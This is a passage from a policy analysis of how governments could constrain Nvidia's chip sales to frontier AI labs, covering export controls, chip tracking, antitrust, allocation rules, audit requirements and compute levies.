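An export ban costs the supplier less if other customers want the chips. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier limits on sales to China. Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). Few customers elsewhere wanted a deliberately weakened chip, whereas Nvidia has had plenty of other buyers for Blackwell, a much stronger chip that it may not sell to China.

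The contest models suggest that a ban hurts the supplier most when the banned lab stays in the race. Five equal labs that all use Nvidia's chips spend a total of 0.8V on them, where V is the value of the prize. If a ban drives one lab out, the remaining four have better odds, so each buys more chips, and together they spend 0.75V. But if the banned lab keeps up by using Huawei's chips, the other four spend only 0.64V. A supplier would thus oppose a ban, but if one were imposed anyway, it would want the ban to force the lab out.

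Nvidia opposed limits on chip exports. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that limited chip exports to most of the world, and Nvidia called it a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department then began to review such exports case by case instead of refusing them by default, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Newsday described the approval as a sign of Huang's influence with the president, and reported that a group of Democratic senators objected because the chips could help China's military.

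Congress has been less accommodating. The table lists four bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three of them and the fate of the fourth. The column on Nvidia's interest is an inference from the earlier models.

| Bill | What it would do | Nvidia's interest | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China | Loses some freedom to choose its customers | Dropped from the defence bill in 2025 |
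| AI Overwatch Act | Ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and let Congress block other licences | Loses few sales now, but can't return before mid-2028 | Headed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for chips shipped abroad | Bears the cost of compliance, but learns more about its customers | Headed for the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Gains if Huawei can make fewer chips | Headed for the defence bill |

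Of these measures, only the Gain AI Act deals with which buyers Nvidia serves first. In a shortage, putting American buyers first costs Nvidia nothing if they pay as much as Chinese ones. Nvidia would still have had reason to object, because the law would have given American buyers a claim to chips that the company could otherwise allocate as it liked. Nvidia lobbied against the bill in 2025 with White House backing. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million on the effort.

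The other three bills entered the Senate's defence package in July 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. In September, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that both chipmakers were asking the Trump administration to remove or soften the provisions. News then broke that Huang had had a relationship with a woman whom American officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia. In *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (Reuters, 2026), lawmakers said the news made the bills more likely to pass.

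By early December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed all three, which removed the last obstacle to including them in the defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, as it has every year for more than half a century. Huang, who had resigned in November and then returned as chief executive, testified before Scott's committee on 3 December. Banks said at the hearing that Huang now claimed to support the kind of bill his company had fought.

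Nvidia's Chinese sales had by then shrunk to $2.4 billion a quarter, about 2% of its revenue, and all came from less advanced chips. The company had little left to lose from a ban, so Huang's new support for one is weak evidence of how Nvidia would respond to a rule that limited sales to American labs.

### Making the supplier enforce the rules

A government can also allow the sale but require the supplier to check what happens to the chips afterwards. This makes sense because Nvidia knows its products and customers better than any official does, but its incentive to look closely varies with the state of the market.

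Nvidia should enforce export controls better when chips are scarce than when demand is weak. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. In a shortage, Nvidia can refuse a buyer who plans to smuggle the chip into China and earn the same $30,000 from an honest customer. When no other customer is waiting, refusing the smuggler costs Nvidia $30,000. A seller that cared only about profit would then avoid investigating the buyer unless the expected penalty was larger than that. If regulators catch one case in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $600,000 a chip.

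Smuggling still happened during the shortage. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang conceded at the hearing that computers with Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally. *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (CBS News, 2026) reports that he also planned to say Nvidia had not knowingly sold to companies that diverted chips. Both statements can be true, because a supplier that sells through assemblers and cloud companies can unintentionally lose track of its chips.

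Tracking chips would make this harder. A trusted server can send a message to a chip and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a round trip of a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is within 150 kilometres of the server. In March 2026, Nvidia's trade association called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's own representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill. If his account is right, the obstacle was not technical, but Foster has nothing from Nvidia in writing and the company did not comment.

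On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out GPUs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and cites an estimate that such methods locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. This can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whose model it is training.

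Remote use needs a different kind of check. Under a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, a foreign data centre needs a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this scale, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia plans to apply the rule worldwide. Nvidia has to know who rents from its customers to do this.

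Nvidia now requires neoclouds to list their customers, and how much capacity each one needs, before it allocates them any chips, according to a report by The Information cited in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia can also take chips back if a neocloud's data centre falls behind schedule. It has not published these requirements.

Such lists would help catch smugglers, but they could also make it easier for the supplier to help laggards, which is the third premise. If Nvidia knows that a neocloud's next 50,000 GPUs are for a particular lab, it can speed up or delay that lab without dealing with it directly. A security rule may thus give the supplier more power over the race. A government could limit this by having neoclouds report to an official body, which would tell Nvidia only whether a sale was allowed.

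Nvidia has opposed controls built into the chip more firmly. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", since hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). The security argument has merit, because anyone who stole the means of disabling a million chips could do enormous damage. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to make it. A foreign government will hesitate to build on chips that Washington can switch off, and Huawei could use that concern to sell its own chips.

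### What Nvidia has promised voluntarily

On 29 September 2026, Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company that trains or deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outsider to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

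The accord creates no legal duty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. The accord sets no limit on the speed of development, and by Gan's calculations it would not slow the race. None of its four layers covers chip sales. Nvidia may have some work to do under the accord if its free models count as frontier models, but its main business can continue as before.

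A slowdown, however, would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. Suppose frontier labs account for 40% of that demand and devote half of their compute to research. An agreement to halve that research would remove 10% of the demand. During a shortage, other customers would buy the chips at a somewhat lower price, but once the shortage ended, Nvidia would lose those sales. At the accord's signing, in the same month as Amodei's call for slower development, Huang said, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." He endorsed safety measures without accepting that any of them might take time. Amodei also signed the accord but called it only "a start".

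Nvidia's board has also set up a standing committee on national security and export controls, and the company is creating a team for the same subjects. Promises of this kind are most believable while Congress is watching, because they may persuade it to legislate less. They would be a weak basis for rules that had to last through a slump in chip sales.

### Competition authorities and Nvidia

Competition law gives governments another way to constrain the supplier. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that authorities in the United States, the European Union, Britain, France, South Korea and China have examined Nvidia's conduct.

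The US Department of Justice sent Nvidia questionnaires in 2024 and, according to press reports, followed them with a subpoena that September, although Nvidia denied receiving one. Officials wanted to know whether Nvidia made it hard to switch to other chips, and whether it gave better prices and earlier deliveries to customers that used its products exclusively. Favouring those customers would be similar to Intel's use of rebates.

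French investigators raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 study of the AI industry, the French competition authority raised the possibility of price fixing, restricted production, unfair contracts and discrimination. It also expressed concern about CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. The study described risks and did not establish a violation, although Kirkwood treats it as a finding that Nvidia was probably abusing its position. The authority later confirmed a separate investigation of Nvidia.

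China's inquiry concerned promises Nvidia made when it bought the networking company Mellanox. Some observers saw it as retaliation for export controls, and China dropped it after reaching a trade agreement with the United States. Britain's authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments among a handful of large technology companies, including Nvidia, but had taken no formal action. As of December 2025, Kirkwood judged that the inquiries had largely stalled. One explanation is that governments that want more AI infrastructure need Nvidia's chips and may not want to antagonise the company, which decides when the chips arrive.

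The Federal Trade Commission studied cloud companies' investments in AI labs. As Jing describes its report, OpenAI and Anthropic had to commit to spending on the clouds of their investors, Microsoft and Amazon, which made it hard for smaller clouds to compete for the labs' business. OpenAI found the requirements so restrictive that it threatened to complain to antitrust authorities. Nvidia's 2025 letter of intent with OpenAI had a similar structure, tying each instalment of its investment to new Nvidia systems.

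### Why a refused lab would struggle in court

American law gives a monopolist wide freedom to choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then stopped. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the company because it had given up profitable business to weaken its competitor. Some courts have also held that a monopolist must share an "essential facility" that others cannot do without.

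In *Trinko* (2004), a case about access to Verizon's telephone network, the Court narrowed both ideas. It doubted that monopolists have a general duty to deal with everyone equally, and it did not want judges to set prices. Jing reads current law as requiring a plaintiff to show that the monopolist gave up profitable sales and that only a wish to harm competitors can explain why.

During a shortage, a lab that Nvidia had moved to the back of the queue would find it nearly impossible to challenge the decision under antitrust law. Nvidia would have sold the same chips to another lab at the same price, so it would have sacrificed no profit. The lab would also have to explain how it competes with Nvidia, which sells chips and gives its models away. And it could hardly call Nvidia's chips essential while Google trains leading models without them. Nvidia's allocation decisions are therefore hardest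 to challenge when chips are scarce, which is also when they most affect the race.

The doctrine is even less useful against a supplier that props up a laggard. It concerns suppliers that exclude a company, whereas this supplier keeps a company in the market, which competition authorities would normally welcome.

### Equal access can tighten the race

Most proposals for fairer access to compute come from people who want more competition. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that the United States should help new developers and increase the number of compute providers. A market with only a few developers, all building ever larger language models, risks becoming a "digital monoculture" whose members share the same blind spots. Corrigan concedes that competition can go too far. Research has found an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation,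 in which some competition encourages companies to innovate but a great deal leaves them too little profit to pay for research.

The same policies could also increase the risk of catastrophe. If small labs get chips on the same terms as large ones, more of them stay in the race, and in several of the models in earlier sections, adding labs makes the race more dangerous. The effect may be small, because a lab with a thousandth of OpenAI's budget is not a serious competitor to OpenAI, whatever it pays per chip. Equal access matters most to labs that would find competing worthwhile if they could get chips on slightly better terms.

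One of Corrigan's examples is AT&T, whose laboratories invented the answering machine and the speakerphone while it held a telephone monopoly. AT&T kept both off the market for fear that they would hurt its business. A 1956 settlement made it license more than 7,800 patents, and economists have found that this increased later invention outside telecommunications by 15%. Corrigan counts the withheld products as a loss, while people who want one lab to have a long lead hope that it would withhold a dangerous model in much the same way. But AT&T was protecting its income, not the public, and a lab with that motive might well withhold a harmless model and release a dangerous one.

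### Published allocation rules and equal prices

A published rule for allocating scarce chips would stop Nvidia from quietly moving a lab to the front of the queue. To help a lab, Nvidia would then have to use discounts, loans or investments, which are more expensive and easier to see. In terms of the third premise, the rule raises *k*, the cost of help, without changing what a close race is worth.

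Choosing a rule for allocating chips is difficult. If Nvidia shares out its chips in proportion to orders, customers will inflate their orders. Suppose there are 100 chips, and one lab orders 60 and another orders 90, so they get 40 and 60. If the larger lab doubles its order to 180, it gets 75 and the smaller one gets 25, so the smaller lab has to inflate its order as well. Large deposits would discourage this, but they favour labs with cash. Serving finished data centres first, as Nvidia says it does, favours large customers. An auction would be simple and hard to manipulate, but it would send most of the chips to the richest bidders.

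Labs could also see the rule without seeing each other's deliveries, which a regulator could still see. If deliveries were published, every lab would know how close its competitors were. That knowledge increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, though it makes restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's.

A ban on charging labs different prices would prevent both a discount for the laggard and a surcharge for the leader. The United States has had a law of this type, the Robinson-Patman Act, since 1936, but it covers goods and not services, so it would not apply to compute rented from a cloud company. Equal prices may also strengthen the supplier, judging by Rey and Tirole's argument and Grennan's figures for stents. In the earlier example with one captive lab, when Nvidia had to charge a single price, it did best by giving up the other lab's business.

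That lab would move to a rival's chips at about the same cost, if the rival had any to spare. In a shortage the rival might have none, and the ban would then hurt the labs that had worked hardest to become independent of Nvidia. Anthropic is one of those labs and also one of the leaders, so the ban could close the gap between the leaders and other labs, which it was meant to stop Nvidia from doing. Nvidia could also get around the ban by offering longer payment terms or paying a generous price for a lab's shares. Publishing chip allocations seems the better of the two measures, because it targets the cheapest and least visible kind of favour and leaves labs free to bargain.

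### Limits on stakes in customers

A cap on how much of a lab a chipmaker may own would address Jing's concern that Nvidia might serve the labs it has invested in before others. It would do little about Nvidia's interest in a fast race, because Nvidia gains far more from a lab's chip purchases than from its small share of the lab's profit. Nvidia would have to own about 75% of a lab before its interest in the lab's profit offset its interest in selling chips.

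The cap would have a greater effect on the labs' funding. OpenAI could replace Nvidia's investment fairly easily, but this would probably be harder for Reflection AI, which got two-fifths of a funding round from Nvidia. Labs that lost Nvidia's investment might turn to Google or Amazon, which compete with them directly. A cap on shares alone would not cover guarantees and promises to rent, and Nvidia has committed more to OpenAI in these ways than by buying shares. If these deals carried the same condition that a site use almost only Nvidia's systems, the labs would be no freer than before to use other suppliers.

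A narrower rule could let Nvidia invest in a lab but forbid it from requiring the lab to spend the money on Nvidia chips. Nvidia would then invest less, since much of its return on these deals comes from the chips it sells through them. It would make only the investments that were worthwhile for the shares alone.

### No audit, no chips

The accord asks for outside audits but sets no penalty for failing one. A government could enforce the audits by forbidding chipmakers and cloud companies to supply any lab that had not passed. Every lab would then have to take precautions at the same time, so none would fall behind by being careful. This is why labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* accept far more delay under a common rule than they would alone.

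The threat to refuse a lab new chips is strong even though the lab keeps the ones it already has, and it is strongest when labs are growing quickly. OpenAI's compute has been doubling roughly every six months. A lab growing at that rate would have half as much compute as planned after six months without deliveries. If its compute grew by 50% a year instead, it would be only 18% short. For labs that rent chips, a regulator could also require cloud companies to end the lease.

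If one lab failed an audit during a chip shortage, Nvidia would lose little, because another lab would buy the chips. But Nvidia has guaranteed some of OpenAI's rent and power bills. If OpenAI failed an audit and could not get chips for its new data centres, it might default on those bills, and Nvidia would have to pay them. A supplier that has guaranteed a lab's bills has a financial interest in that lab passing, so it should have no part in choosing the auditor or judging the result. This conflict of interest may be the best argument for limiting guarantees, stronger than the worry about favouritism.

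The audit is the weak point because nobody has a reliable test for whether a future system will cause a catastrophe, although auditors can check whether a lab monitors its models and how it uses its compute. A demanding audit based on poor tests would slow every lab down for little benefit, while an easy audit would give labs an official certificate to show their critics. Large labs can afford more lawyers and paperwork, so a fixed cost of compliance would drive out small labs first. That would make the race less crowded, which is safer in some of the safety models, but it would be an unintended effect of the audit.

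### A levy on compute

A tax on every unit of compute would apply equally to all labs. In the lottery model, total spending does not depend on the price, so if Nvidia leaves its own price unchanged, a 25% tax cuts each lab's purchases and performance by a fifth but leaves the odds the same. The tax slows the race without making it less close, and does so more directly than any other measure here.

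In a shortage, however, the levy comes out of Nvidia's margin, and the labs get as many chips as before. If factories can make only a million chips, buyers bid the price up until demand falls to a million, regardless of how much of the price goes to the government. The levy would slow the race only later, by making Nvidia less willing to pay for new factories.

A levy set as a percentage of the chip price slightly weakens the supplier's motive to prop up the laggard, while a fixed levy per chip doesn't weaken it. In the earlier example of a shortage, Nvidia gained $18 billion when the laggard caught up. A fixed levy of $10,000 a chip reduces Nvidia's profit by the same amount whether or not the laggard catches up, so the gain is still $18 billion. A levy of 20% of the price reduces the gain to $14.4 billion.

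Google could easily avoid a levy set as a percentage of the chip price, because it pays itself for its TPUs. A levy based on computing capacity would treat chipmakers more fairly but lose the advantage of a levy on price. Labs could also move their training abroad unless other countries imposed the same levy. Whether more expensive compute makes AI safer depends, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues, on how steeply the cost of safety rises with performance. Exempting safety work from the levy would help in either case, if auditors could identify that work.

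Another risk is political, because a government that earns money from chip sales has a reason to want more of them. Under the H200 arrangement, $1 billion of sales to China at a 75% margin would give the government $250 million, its 25% share of revenue, and leave Nvidia $500 million after costs. Giving the government's proceeds to an independent fund for safety research would reduce this incentive, though the fund would then have it too.

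### More chip suppliers

If AMD, Google and others sold more chips to outside labs, Nvidia would have less power to favour some labs over others, because a lab it neglected could buy elsewhere. Antitrust authorities could help by stopping Nvidia from penalising customers that buy other chips, and governments could pay for software that makes switching easier. The first of Corrigan's three policy goals is to increase competition among compute providers.

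Competition would also make chips cheaper once the shortage ended. If Nvidia's margin fell from 75% to 50%, a chip that costs $10,000 to make would sell for $20,000 instead of $40,000. Labs could then buy twice as much compute with the same budgets, which would speed up the race. Nvidia would still want several labs to sell to, because in the model based on Hart and Tirole, the rival chip made several labs more profitable for the supplier than one.

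With five major chipmakers instead of one, governments would have more companies to supervise, though still only a few. Voluntary restraint would weaken, because a chipmaker that refused to sell to a reckless lab could expect the lab to buy from a competitor. Binding law would therefore be more necessary. Controlling companies further upstream, as the MATCH Act does, would also be more useful, since every chipmaker depends on the same few factories and machines.

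### The risk of a single favoured lab

Each of these measures gives someone discretion that they could use to choose which lab wins. They could be tempted to do so for safety reasons as well as corrupt ones, since Jensen and colleagues' result on very large discounts and Dziuda's case for fewer competitors both provide a safety argument for it. A government that took them literally would leave one or two companies in control of the most capable AI.

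Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that careless control of compute could centralise power. A favoured lab could charge customers what it liked, and would have little to fear from regulation by a government whose army and ministries relied on its models. Governments' dependence on Nvidia, which Kirkwood describes, is a mild version of this problem. The theoretical gain in safety also depends on the winner using its cheap compute for safety, and nobody could make it do so once its competitors were gone.

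A regulator could guard against this concentration of power by capping any lab's share of new compute. A cap of 40% would ensure that at least three labs could stay in the race. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds that a race between three labs is much more likely to end in catastrophe than a race between two, so the cap could greatly raise that risk. Holding every lab to the same conditions avoids some of this difficulty. If any lab that passes the audit can buy chips on the same terms, the government decides how carefully the labs must work but not which one wins.
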